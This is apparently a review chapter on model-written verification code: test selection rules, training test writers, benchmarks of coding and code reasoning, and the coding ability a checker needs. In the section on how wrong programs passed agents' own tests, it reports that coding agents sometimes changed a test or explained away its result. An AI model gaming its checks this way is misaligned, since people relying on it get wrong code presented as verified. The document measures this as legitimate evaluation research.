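Another option is to ask the model only for test inputs, run all the programs on them, and choose from the largest group that gives the same outputs. The model writes no expected outputs, so wrong ones can't affect the choice. *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Yi and Zhu, 2026) compared several sources of inputs using Gemini models on HumanEval+. With Gemini 3 Flash, accuracy was 86.6% when the inputs came from the examples in the problem description and 89.4% when they were random. It rose to 97.2% when the model first listed categories of input, such as an empty list or a sorted list with duplicates, and then wrote inputs for each.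 Changing the selection rule while keeping the same inputs changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

This method still chooses the wrong program when most of the programs share a bug. For the input 3 in the squaring example, three programs return 6 and two return 9, so the method chooses a program that returns 6. Jiang and colleagues counted 119 errors in which a correct program existed but their method didn't choose it. In 88 of them, the single program the model wrote without random sampling was correct. Such errors were rare, averaging at most 2.7% of problems, but they show that sampling many programs and taking the most common behaviour can do worse than asking the model for one program.

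The selection rule matters more when many of the tests are wrong. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACES*, point out that a test is useful for choosing between programs if correct programs pass it more often than wrong ones do. They measure this by the difference between the two pass rates:

δ = share of correct programs that pass − share of wrong programs that pass

A correct test that every program passes has a δ of zero and doesn't affect the ranking. A test with a negative δ favours the wrong programs. In the squaring example, `square(3) == 9` has a δ of 1 and the two toxic tests have a δ of −1.

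The pipeline can't calculate δ directly, because that would require knowing which programs are correct. ACES sets one test aside, ranks the programs by the remaining tests, and checks whether the programs that pass the test it set aside rank higher than those that fail it. It repeats this for each test and gives more weight to the tests whose results agree with the others.

On HumanEval+, with programs and tests written by the older model GPT-3.5-Turbo, the best version of ACES chose a correct program for 74.4% of problems. Counting the tests each program passed gave 69.5%, and CodeT gave 67.9%. On MBPP, CodeT did better than counting, with 71.9% against 68.6%, and ACES reached 72.4%.

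The reasoning behind ACES requires the tests to favour correct programs on average. In the squaring example they don't, because two of the three tests that separate the programs favour the bug. Sun and colleagues found 14 MBPP tasks on which the average quality of the tests was very low, and no rule they compared solved more than one of them.

### How many tests a vote needs

The simplest selection rule is a majority vote, which picks the program that passes the most tests. In *CVeDRL*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) work out how good the tests must be for this rule to succeed. Their analysis uses p, the probability that a test's expected output is right, and c, the probability that the test reaches the fault in a wrong program. They estimate c by branch coverage, the share of a program's alternative paths that the tests run.

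A correct program passes a test with probability p. In their model, a wrong program fails only if the test reaches the fault and its expected output is right, so it passes with probability 1 − pc. The correct program's average lead per test is therefore

Δ = p − (1 − pc) = p(1 + c) − 1

This is positive only if p is greater than 1/(1 + c). More than half of the tests must be right if they always reach the fault, and more than two-thirds if they reach it half the time.

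Even when Δ is positive, a wrong program can win by luck if there are few tests. After M independent tests, the probability that a particular wrong program has caught up with the correct one is at most exp(−MΔ²/2). If there are N candidates and a share q of them is correct, there are (1 − q)N wrong programs that could do this. Adding up their probabilities gives the number of tests that is enough to choose correctly with probability q′:

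M ≥ 2 ln[(1 − q)N / (1 − q′)] / Δ²

Shi and colleagues apply this formula to 100 candidate programs that GPT-4o-mini wrote for HumanEval+, with q at 82.57%, q′ at 87.05% and coverage at 96%. The formula gives 71 as the number of tests needed if 70% of the tests are right, but only 30 if 80% are right. Coverage matters just as much, since the number rises to about 245 when 80% of the tests are right but coverage is only 50%. Increasing the candidates from 100 to 1,000 has a much smaller effect, raising the number of tests from 30 to about 45.

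The formula includes only the number of candidates and the share that are wrong, though Shi and colleagues describe the analysis as also covering candidate diversity. Whether the wrong programs share a bug makes no difference, because the vote scores each program separately. CodeT, by contrast, gives a buggy program a higher score when more programs share its bug.

The formula is only a rough guide because its assumptions are too simple. It assumes that at least one candidate is correct and that the tests' errors are independent, but the two toxic tests in the squaring example come from the same misreading. More tests like those would only increase the buggy program's lead. Branch coverage can also be misleading. A program that doubles a number instead of squaring it has no branches, so any test covers all of it, but `square(2) == 4` doesn't expose the fault. The formula is too pessimistic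 in one respect, because it assumes that wrong programs pass every test with a wrong expected output. If the expected output is a random slip, most programs will fail the test, whether or not they are correct.

### Training a small model to write tests

The analysis suggests training a test writer for accuracy and coverage together. Shi and colleagues did this with a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. They gave it correct programs and used reinforcement learning to penalise tests that crashed or expected the wrong output. Tests that passed earned a reward that rose with their coverage, most steeply near full coverage, to encourage the model to test unusual cases. Rewards were also higher for more complex programs.

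On MBPP+, the share of its tests that passed on correct code rose from 40.3% to 83.7%, compared with 66.1% for GPT-4o. Branch coverage rose from 90.1% to 97.4%. Shi and colleagues then used the tests to choose among programs written by GPT-4o-mini:

| Test writer or method | Accuracy on MBPP+ |
|---|---|
| No selection | 71.32% |
| CodeT | 73.28% |
| Qwen3-0.6B before training | 73.74% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.04% |
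| Qwen3-0.6B after training | 76.93% |

The trained model did better than a general model more than 50 times its size, and about ten tests gave most of the benefit. On LiveCodeBench, its tests raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 34.9% to 39.3%, slightly more than the 32B model's tests did.

The 83.7% may overstate how reliable the tests are in use. The prompt includes the program as well as the problem, so the model can work out the expected outputs from the code when the program is correct, but may copy the program's fault into them when it is wrong. Shi and colleagues say that the tests filter out incorrect code but still don't reliably distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. They suggest planting faults in programs during training so that the model learns to write tests that catch them.

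## How reliable model-written code is

A model-written checker is useful only if its code works as intended. This depends on three abilities that researchers usually measure separately: writing correct code, writing tests that accept correct programs and reject faulty ones, and understanding what existing code does. A model can be good at one and poor at another, so its score on an ordinary coding benchmark is a weak predictor of how well it writes checkers.

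### Writing code and writing tests

Hamdi and colleagues measured coding and test writing on the same problems. They gave 15 models 17 finite element tasks. Each task was to write a Python function that met a detailed description. The tasks cover 11 different problems, because some repeat a problem with fewer helper functions supplied. Each model made five attempts at each task and couldn't run code. A program counted as correct if its output matched a reference program's on every input in a fixed set.

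The models also wrote tests for the same functions, again with five attempts per task. The prompt described what each test should examine, so the models didn't have to decide what to test. A test succeeded only if it accepted the reference program and rejected every faulty program the researchers had assigned to it.

| Model | Developer | Correct programs | Successful tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 87.1% | 49.9% |
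| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 82.4% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | 80.0% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 78.8% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 78.8% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 68.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 68.2% | 76.5% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 62.4% | 42.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 57.6% | 48.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 54.1% | 74.3% |
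| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 52.9% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 51.8% | 44.4% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | Meta | 40.0% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | 32.9% | 36.5% |

Across the 15 models, the correlation between scores for writing code and scores for writing tests was only about 0.46. Claude Fable 5.1 was the best at writing code, but only half of its tests succeeded. GPT-5.6 Luna came eleventh at writing code and third at writing tests. The models' rankings are safer to compare than their percentages, because a program had to be right on every input, while a set of tests earned partial credit if some of them succeeded.

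Models' success at writing code and at writing tests differed most on particular tasks. One task asked for the shape functions of a triangular element, which are formulas for interpolating values across it. Only 4 of 75 attempts were correct, yet seven models wrote successful tests for these functions every time, probably because shape functions must take known values at the element's corners, and a test can check this without deriving them. On a plate-bending task with all the helper functions supplied, 14 of the 15 models wrote a correct program in all five attempts, but nine models never wrote a successful test.

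Three of the 17 tasks involve plate bending, and none of Fable's tests succeeded on them. Without those three tasks, Fable's test score would be about 61% and Astra's 85%, so most of the gap between them would remain.

A test that rejects the reference program would cause false rejections in a checker, and one that accepts a faulty program would cause false acceptances. The test score combines both kinds of failure, so it can't be converted into true positive and true negative rates.

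### One success in three attempts, or three

Six of the models also did the coding tasks as agents that could run code and revise it before submitting. Hamdi and colleagues used two harnesses. SimpleAgent only lets the model run Python and submit its work, while OpenHands, a general framework for coding agents, adds tools such as file editing, a command line and a web browser. Each cell in the table gives the estimated chances that at least one of three attempts succeeds and that all three do, in that order.

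| Model | No execution | SimpleAgent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.6% / 65.9% | 96.5% / 77.1% | 91.2% / 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.1% / 52.4% | 85.3% / 64.1% | 88.2% / 72.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 81.8% / 42.9% | 85.3% / 57.1% | 72.9% / 30.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.2% / 42.9% | 78.2% / 41.2% | 71.2% / 42.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.6% / 38.8% | 80.6% / 38.2% | 76.5% / 37.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.4% / 14.1% | 80.0% / 53.5% | 67.6% / 27.1% |

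These estimates come from the five attempts at each task, which can form ten different groups of three. If c of the five succeeded, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − C(5 − c, 3)/10

chance of three successes = C(c, 3)/10

where C(n, 3) is the number of ways to choose three things from n. With three successes in five attempts, every group of three includes at least one success, but only one group in ten consists entirely of successes. The two estimates are therefore 100% and 10%.

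Claude Opus 5 with SimpleAgent has an average chance of 96.5% of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only 77.1% of succeeding in all three. The gap comes from four of the 17 tasks. The model succeeded in all five attempts on the other 13 tasks, but in only three, two, two and one of the five attempts on these four. Their chances of at least one success in three are therefore 100%, 90%, 90% and 60%, which barely lowers the first average. Their chance of three successes is 10% for the first task and zero for the rest, which accounts for the whole shortfall in the second average.

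The higher figure matters when a pipeline can identify the correct program among several candidates, for example by running tests. A pipeline usually has no way to identify a correct checker, so the success rate of a single attempt, which was 85.9% for Opus 5 with SimpleAgent, is a better guide. If the pipeline writes a new checker for every task, the chance of three successes in a row shows how quickly failures add up.

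Being able to run code helped more often than it hurt. Out of 102 combinations of model and task, SimpleAgent increased successes in 41 and reduced them in 12. OpenHands increased them in 31 and reduced them in 18, partly because 83 of its 510 runs reached a token or time limit, compared with 9 for SimpleAgent. Running code didn't always make a model more consistent. With SimpleAgent, Luna became more likely to succeed at least once, but its chance of three successes stayed at about 38%.

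### How wrong programs got past the agents' own tests

The six models submitted 926 programs as agents, and 249 (27%) were wrong, even though the agent had run some check of its own each time. Three language models labelled the weaknesses in the agents' checking, and GPT-6 Astra settled the 145 cases where their labels differed. A case could have several labels.

| Weakness in the agent's checking | Share of the 249 |
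|---|---|
| The tests left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs | 73.1% |
| The agent relied on general consistency checks | 70.3% |
| The test and the program shared an error | 28.5% |
| The agent changed the test or explained away its result | 12.0% |
| The agent changed the program after testing it | 6.0% |
| The test was too lenient to catch a meaningful error | 4.4% |

Poor coverage and generic checks often occurred together, and 220 of the 249 cases had at least one of them. For example, GLM-5.2 confirmed that the stiffness matrix in its vibration program was symmetric and that the simulated object responded properly to being moved as a whole. Any correct program has these properties, but so do many incorrect ones, including this one, which failed on a distorted shape.

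An error is harder for an agent to notice when its tests and program share it, because testing more cases may only produce more agreement between them. Kimi K3's misreading of a material parameter, described earlier, is an example. Kimi's tests and program shared an error in 16 of its 37 wrong submissions, the highest proportion among the six models.

Nobody labelled the 677 correct submissions, and many of the agents that wrote them may have tested just as little. The percentages therefore don't show how much each weakness raises the risk of failure.

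### Giving the tests to another model

These results led Hamdi and colleagues to try using separate models to write and test the program. Both models receive the task description, but the tester gets only a compiled version of the program, which it can run but whose source code it can't read. The tester writes tests from the description and keeps them for later versions. It sends the coder written feedback with the names of the failed tests, and only it can approve a submission.

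| Coder | Tester | Correct programs | At least one in three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | 92.9% | 97.6% | 88.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | 88.2% | 91.8% | 84.7% |

In one run, Fable's first program for a task about stretching a rubber-like material matched a known solution to within about 10⁻¹¹. Astra tried other loads and meshes, and 7 of its 15 tests failed. Fable corrected one calculation, which left four failures. Astra then moved the whole boundary by the same amount and found that an interior point didn't move with it. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative, and its third version passed all 27 tests Astra had written by then, as well as the benchmark.

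Both pairs were more consistent than either model alone without running code. Alone, Astra had a 68.8% chance of three successes and Fable had a 79.4% chance. Each model alone had a 93.5% chance of at least one success, and only the pair with Astra as coder did better. However, the study did not test either model alone as an agent, so some of the improvement may come simply from running and revising code. Hamdi and colleagues call the experiment exploratory and recommend comparing pairs with single agents that have the same computing budget.

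The pair with Fable as tester did better, even though Fable had scored far lower than Astra at writing tests. Most of the difference between the pairs came from the hardest plate-bending task, on which Astra had written three correct programs without running code and Fable none. Three of five attempts again succeeded with Astra as coder, and none with Fable. The testers approved 16 wrong programs out of 170, 15 of them on that task and the shape-function task. So a separate tester didn't make up for a coder that couldn't solve the problem.

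### Code that departs from its own formulation

A model can also plan a program correctly and then write code that does something else. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this in *ORSMT* using optimization problems, such as deciding how many trucks and trains to use with limited resources. The model first writes a mathematical formulation of the problem, which gives the quantities to choose, the constraints on them and what to maximize or minimize. It then writes a program to solve the problem. They tested Qwen2.5-Instruct models from 2024 with 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote one formulation and one program for each of 3,034 problems.

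To compare the two, Zhang and colleagues used a solver that can determine whether any values at all satisfy a given set of formulas. This covers every possible decision, whereas ordinary tests cover only a sample. They define the differences as follows:

- The code **adds** a constraint if some decision satisfies the whole written formulation but violates that constraint in the code.
- The code **drops** a written constraint if some decision that the code allows violates it.

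Constraints that follow from the others don't count as differences. The solver completed this comparison for 951 pairs of formulation and code. The code added at least one constraint in 546 pairs and dropped at least one in 415, and it did both in 266 pairs. The constraints agreed in the remaining 256.

The solver proved 7,867 pairs equivalent, and the 951 pairs appear to come entirely from another 1,905 that it had already shown to differ in some way, so these aren't error rates for all of the models' output. Such mismatches became much rarer in larger models, falling from 33.2% of problems at 1.5 billion parameters to 3.4% at 72 billion. The more common failure, at 32.9% of all outputs, was code that yielded no usable model, often because it crashed.

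Both kinds of mismatch would make a checker give wrong verdicts. If it were checking whether a plan is allowed, an added constraint would make it reject some valid plans, and a dropped one would make it accept some invalid plans.

A correct final answer doesn't rule out such a mistake. In one problem, the 14-billion-parameter model wrote that there must be at least as many planes as boats, but its code required at least as many boats as planes. Both versions give the correct maximum of 623, because the best plan uses 89 trains and no boats or planes. The code passed ReLoop, a method that checks a program by running it and changing its inputs.

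ReLoop's execution check flagged only 181 of the 1,897 pairs known to differ. It wasn't designed to compare code with a formulation, so this mainly shows that running a program reveals little about whether it matches the formulation. Opt-Verifier, which uses a language model as a judge, flagged 87% of the pairs that differed but also 58% of the equivalent pairs.

Even when the formulation and code agree, they may both misstate the problem. In another case, the smallest model omitted two minimum-quality requirements for tour packages from both the formulation and the code, and the program's solution was to buy nothing. The cheapest plan that meets the requirements costs 16,300.

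### Predicting what a program will do

Researchers often test whether models understand code by giving them a program and an input and asking for the output, without letting them run anything. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) uses 400 cases built from 371 Python and C++ programs, with four questions per case. Two ask for the program's final output, one with an input that takes few steps to process and one with an input that takes more. In one case, the program goes through a loop 5 times with the first input and 1,002 times with the second. The other two questions ask for the values of certain variables partway through a loop and just after it ends.

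| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside loop | Values after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |

All four models used a high level of reasoning. Setting Sol's reasoning to the minimum lowered its accuracy over all the questions it answered from 74.8% to 25.2%. The models did worst on 30 cases that use a routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. On these cases, Sol answered 6 of the 120 questions and the other models answered none.

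Length may not be the only reason the longer runs are harder, because changing the input also changes the numbers involved and the branches the program takes. The questions about variables also require a more complicated answer format.

A model can reach the correct output through faulty reasoning. In *CoRE*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that models sometimes predict a program's final output correctly but get the intermediate values wrong. Accuracy also varied between programs that do the same thing in different ways, so the models weren't reliably following what the code does.

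Training can improve these predictions without making a model better at programming. Meta trained its Code World Model on step-by-step records of Python programs running. In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter version, training on these records raised accuracy at predicting the output of short functions from 44.6% to 73.9%. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software repairs, barely changed (18.6% to 18.4%). *Debugging code world models* (2026) reports that the finished model correctly predicts 85.0% of the outputs on the same test of short functions, and that 73% of its errors involve text strings, which make up only 46% of the outputs.

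A model that can run a program doesn't need to predict its output. But when it writes a test, it often has to work out the expected result without a correct program to run, which takes similar step-by-step calculation. It also needs to understand the code to find out why a test failed.

### Judging whether two programs are equivalent

Another way to measure a model's understanding of code is to ask it whether two programs always give the same output for the same input. A model that can do this could check a new program against a known solution without running either.

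Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, tested nine models on programs people had written for programming contests. They treated two programs as equivalent if both passed all the contest's tests, and as different if one passed and the other failed. The best model was o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. When both programs were in the same language, it recognised 80% to 84% of the equivalent pairs and 83% to 93% of the different ones. It did about as well when the languages differed.

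o4-mini judged equivalence less accurately on harder problems. From the easiest to the hardest problems, the share of equivalent pairs it accepted fell from 83.0% to 54.2%, and the share of non-equivalent pairs it wrongly accepted rose from 5.5% to 33.3%. When it judged 900 pairs three times each, it gave conflicting answers on 162 (18%).

On *EquiBench* (2025), some small models gave the same answer for almost every pair of programs. Mistral-7B called nearly every pair equivalent, so it was right about almost all the equivalent pairs and almost none of the non-equivalent ones. It scored 51% because the benchmark has equal numbers of both. Overall accuracy can't distinguish this behaviour from guessing, but separate accuracy rates for equivalent and non-equivalent pairs can.

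Newer models still miss some of the difficult cases. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash 81 pairs that o4-mini had repeatedly misjudged, and both also failed on 24 of them. Some of those answers may have been right, because the researchers traced 17 of the 72 failures they examined in detail to problems with the benchmark's labels.

A model's accuracy also depends on how it reads the code. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether two changes to a software project would produce the same test results. The model could search the project's files but not run its code. On 170 pairs chosen to be difficult, it was right 78.2% of the time. Accuracy rose to 88.8% when the prompt required it to write down what each change does, trace every test through the code and cite evidence for its conclusion, though this took almost three times as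 many steps.

In one pair, both changes to Django, a framework for building websites, appeared to print the last two digits of a year. One called `format()`, which the model took to be Python's built-in function. When it followed the template, it searched the file and found that Django defines its own function with that name, which expects a date and crashes when given a number.

The template raised accuracy from 78.0% to 93.0% on equivalent pairs of changes, but only from 78.6% to 82.9% on non-equivalent pairs. Even with the template, the model judged about one in six non-equivalent pairs equivalent, which would be a false acceptance in a checker. On another 200 changes, half of them correct, the model compared each one with a known solution and agreed with the real test results 93.0% of the time. These conditions were more favourable than most checkers face, because the model had both the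 solution and the tests.

### The tests behind the Bun port

Despite these weaknesses, models completed some very large programming jobs in 2026. One was the translation of Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust. Bun's creator describes it in Sumner (2026), *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. Translating Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, took 11 days with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun and employs Sumner.

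Sumner judged the new version by Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million assertions. Because the tests are written in TypeScript, they don't depend on the language Bun itself is written in and could check both versions. In a blog entry titled *8th July 2026* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison called this a crucial factor because it allowed agents to automate much of the work.

Besides the tests, each Claude that wrote code had at least two others checking its changes for mistakes, without seeing the reasoning behind them. One reviewer noticed that the new code would free memory while another library was still using it, an error the Rust compiler hadn't detected. But review didn't replace running the code. Claude first translated the files without compiling them, and Sumner says none of the code worked at that stage, although two reviewers had read every line. The agents then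 fixed the errors the compiler reported and worked through the failing tests.

Even a test suite with a million assertions can miss bugs. Bun's developers had run the same suite on every change to the Zig version, with a tool that detects memory errors, and still had to fix a long list of crashes and memory leaks. They moved to Rust because of these bugs, since its compiler rejects many such errors.

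The port is strong evidence that a model can produce a large working program when it has an existing program to copy and an extensive set of tests to satisfy. Most code-based verification requires the model to write the tests itself, and the port isn't evidence that it can do that.

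## How capable the model must be

When a model codes badly, acting on the checks it writes can make a pipeline's answers worse. A check may crash, print something the pipeline can't read, or compute the wrong thing, and any of these failures can count against a correct answer. Below some level of coding ability, checking in code either doesn't improve answers or makes them worse. Zhou and colleagues' original experiments used a single strong model, so they couldn't show where that level is.

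### When a verdict carries information

Suppose a share p of the answers is correct before checking. With the checker's true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR) as before, keeping only the accepted answers helps if a larger share of them is correct:

p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·(1 − TNR)) > p

Dividing by p and multiplying out gives TPR > p·TPR + (1 − p)·(1 − TNR). Subtracting p·TPR from both sides leaves a factor of 1 − p on each, which cancels as long as some answers are wrong:

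TPR > 1 − TNR

Whether a verdict carries information depends on the checker's true positive rate (TPR), the share of correct answers it accepts, and its true negative rate (TNR), the share of wrong answers it rejects. It doesn't depend on the solver's accuracy, as long as both rates are measured on the answers the checker receives. Statisticians call TPR + TNR − 1 Youden's index, or J. A perfect checker has a J of 1, and a checker that accepts 70% of all answers at random has a J of 0. A checker with a negative J is misleading because it is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a correct one.

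An ordinary bug can give a checker a negative J. For example, the correct answers to a set of problems might often be exact expressions such as 3√3/4, which a clumsy comparison rejects, while many of the wrong answers are whole numbers, which it accepts.

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and a weak checker accepts 40% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 24 correct and 20 wrong, so 54.5% of the accepted answers are correct, which is lower than the solver's 60%. The table compares this weak checker with a useful one that accepts 70% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. The pipeline picks at random from the accepted candidates, or from all candidates if the checker accepts none. *T1* analyses this rule for a solver that is right half the time, and the same reasoning gives these figures.

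| Candidates per problem | Accuracy with the weak checker | Accuracy with the useful checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 57.6% | 72.0% |
| 4 | 55.5% | 81.0% |
| Very many | 54.5% | 84.0% |

With the weak checker, extra candidates only make the result worse, because they give it more chances to prefer a wrong answer.

Even a useful checker can lower the success rate if the pipeline has nothing to fall back on. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a rule under which the pipeline gives no answer when the checker accepts nothing, and this counts as a failure. If a = p·TPR is the chance that a candidate is both correct and accepted, and s = a + (1 − p)·(1 − TNR) is the chance that it is accepted at all, then with N independent candidates

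chance of success = (a/s)·[1 − (1 − s)^N]

With one candidate, the useful checker in the table succeeds only 42% of the time, against 60% without checking. With two it reaches 63%.

J also matters when the verdicts serve as training rewards. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python tasks and corrupted the rewards by different amounts. Accuracy rose during training when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Their analysis predicts that training with any positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with perfect rewards, only more slowly. But the corruption was random, whereas a real checker tends to make the same mistake on the same kind of answer. Training could then make the model give that kind of answer more often, even if J is positive on average.

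### Programs from weaker models

*PAL*, a 2022 paper on solving problems by writing programs, shows an early sign of the limit. Besides Codex, it tested three of OpenAI's general language models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

| Model | Solving in words | Solving by program | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 26.5% | 8.6% | −17.9 |
| text-davinci-002 | 46.9% | 65.8% | +18.9 |
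| text-davinci-003 | 65.3% | 69.8% | +4.5 |

Writing programs hurt the first model's performance but improved that of its successors. Two older code models, both weaker than the Codex version in the main experiments, also did better with programs than in words. So the minimum seems to apply to coding ability in particular, and a model can meet it while being fairly weak overall.

The advantage of programs also depended on variable names. When the example programs in the prompt used single letters instead of meaningful names, Codex's accuracy fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% it reached when it reasoned in words. Variable names don't affect how Python runs a program, so the difference came from how well the model wrote the programs.

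These programs solve problems rather than check answers. Checking an answer by substitution usually takes less skill than solving the problem, so scores for solving problems with programs are a rough measure of a model's ability to check answers and probably underestimate it.

### Who wrote the programs in PROVE

A method from 2024 seems to point the other way, with the biggest benefits going to weak models. Toh, Ghosal and Poria (2024), in *Not All Votes Count!*, introduced PROVE, which works as follows:

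1. The solver writes 16 solutions to a problem in words.
2. A model translates each solution into a Python program.
3. The pipeline runs the programs and keeps the solutions whose answers match their program's output.
4. It returns the most common answer among those it kept, or among all 16 if none matched.

They tested 13 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. The table compares some of the GSM8K results with the best result from voting without this filter.

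| Solver | Vote without filter | PROVE | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.32% | 59.51% | 18.19 |
| Llama-2-13B | 54.44% | 68.08% | 13.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.11% | 73.01% | 6.90 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 48.85% | 53.83% | 4.98 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 71.57% | 74.22% | 2.65 |
| Phi-3-mini | 92.19% | 93.10% | 0.91 |
| Llama-3-8B | 89.61% | 90.14% | 0.53 |

The weakest solver, Llama-2-7B, gained the most, but it didn't write the programs. Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, wrote them for all 13 solvers. On 500 MATH problems, GPT-4o wrote them because Toh and colleagues found that harder problems needed a more capable translator. A weak solver can therefore gain from a stronger code writer, but these results don't show that it could have checked its own answers.

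Phi-3-mini was the only model that checked its own work, and it did so only on the easier benchmarks. It gained 0.91 points on GSM8K, or about 12 of the 1,319 problems. It had little room to improve, but the filter also removed a smaller share of its remaining errors, about 12% compared with 31% for Llama-2-7B.

Phi-3-mini scored 85.67% when it answered each question once. Llama-2-7B scored 26 points lower even with Phi-3-mini checking its solutions, and that method needed 16 solutions and 16 programs per question instead of one solution. Using Phi-3-mini to solve the problems would therefore have worked better than using it as a checker.

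Any decent checker should produce large gains for weak solvers, by arithmetic alone. On a sample of 5,000 solutions, Phi-3-mini's programs had a true positive rate of 97.3% and a true negative rate of 66.1%. If those rates held for every solver, filtering would raise the share of correct solutions from 28% to 53% for Llama-2-7B and from 87% to 95% for Phi-3-mini, before any voting.

Toh and colleagues also tried other code writers for three of the solvers. Llama-3.1-8B, which matched Phi-3-mini's 84.38% accuracy at solving GSM8K problems by program, gave slightly better results for all three. Llama-3-8B, which solved 73.46%, gave worse results for two of them, lowering Mistral-7B's accuracy from 83.24% to 80.29%. Nobody tried a very poor code writer, such as Llama-2-7B itself, so these experiments did not come near the minimum ability needed.

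### Wrong programs and unreadable ones

The same study has some evidence about the limit, because each model also solved the problems by writing programs directly.

| Model on GSM8K | One solution in words | One program | 16 programs, vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 86.35% | 84.38% | 91.36% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 81.88% | 33.06% | 83.32% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 57.71% | 2.81% | 37.00% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 32.22% | 5.23% | 28.43% |
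| Llama-2-7B | 29.80% | 8.49% | 27.22% |

Phi-3-mini did almost as well writing programs as reasoning in words. Qwen2-1.5B solved more than half the problems in words but almost none by writing programs, which at first sight suggests it is far below the minimum capability needed.

Much of this is probably formatting failure, where the model didn't produce a program or an output that the pipeline could use. On all seven benchmarks where Toh and colleagues tested single programs, Qwen2-1.5B did worse than the smaller Qwen2-0.5B. On one of them, where each problem needs a single arithmetic operation, Qwen2-1.5B solved 89.3% of the problems in words and 10.5% by program. A model that understood these problems could probably write one line of arithmetic.

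The votes point the same way. If most of the 16 programs had printed wrong numbers, those would usually have outvoted a rare correct one. A rare correct answer can win if the other programs print nothing usable and so cast no vote. With an independent 2.81% chance of success for each program, the chance that at least one of 16 succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0281)^16 = 36.6%

which is very close to the 37.00% in the table. The match is partly luck, since the 16 programs were random samples and the single program was not. But correct answers must often have had little competition. Llama-3.2-3B is an even clearer case, because voting raised its score from 33% to 83%, slightly more than one solution in words achieved.

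A program that the pipeline can't read is useless as a check, so formatting failures do put a model below the limit in practice. They are easier to fix than poor coding, though. Galanti and colleagues, for example, got far more usable tests just by asking for a different format. It makes sense to read some of the failed programs before deciding that a model is too weak.

Random failures also reduce a vote's accuracy more than J indicates. Suppose a filter rejects 15 of Qwen2-1.5B's 16 written solutions at random, correct and wrong alike. That leaves a single solution instead of a vote among 16, and accuracy drops from 71.57% to roughly 57.71%. PROVE's fallback to a full vote wouldn't prevent this, because it applies only when the filter rejects every solution.

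### Training a small model to check

Training can make a small model capable enough to verify solutions with code. In *T1* (2025), models with 0.36 to 1 billion parameters learned to write checks by training on examples from GPT-4o-mini. For each solution, the small model writes four Python programs that print True or False, and the solution passes if at least one prints True. The same model, with separate training, then judges the passing solutions in words. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 with 64 solutions per problem.

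| Model | Vote only | With judge in words | With judge and programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 5.8% | 7.0% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 42.8% | 44.6% | 47.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 45.8% | 45.4% | 50.6% |

In one case, the solver had to find x when half of 3x − 9 equals x + 37. It incorrectly doubled x + 37 to get 2x + 374 and answered 383. The judge that checked the solution in words approved every step. The program solved the equation, found that x is 83, not 383, and printed False.

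For the 1B model, the reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that the programs reduced the share of wrong solutions accepted from about 18% to about 8%. The share of correct solutions accepted also fell, from 78% to 74%, mainly because of badly written Python. In the earlier example, an == comparison rejected a correct answer because Python's ordinary division had turned an exact fraction into a decimal.

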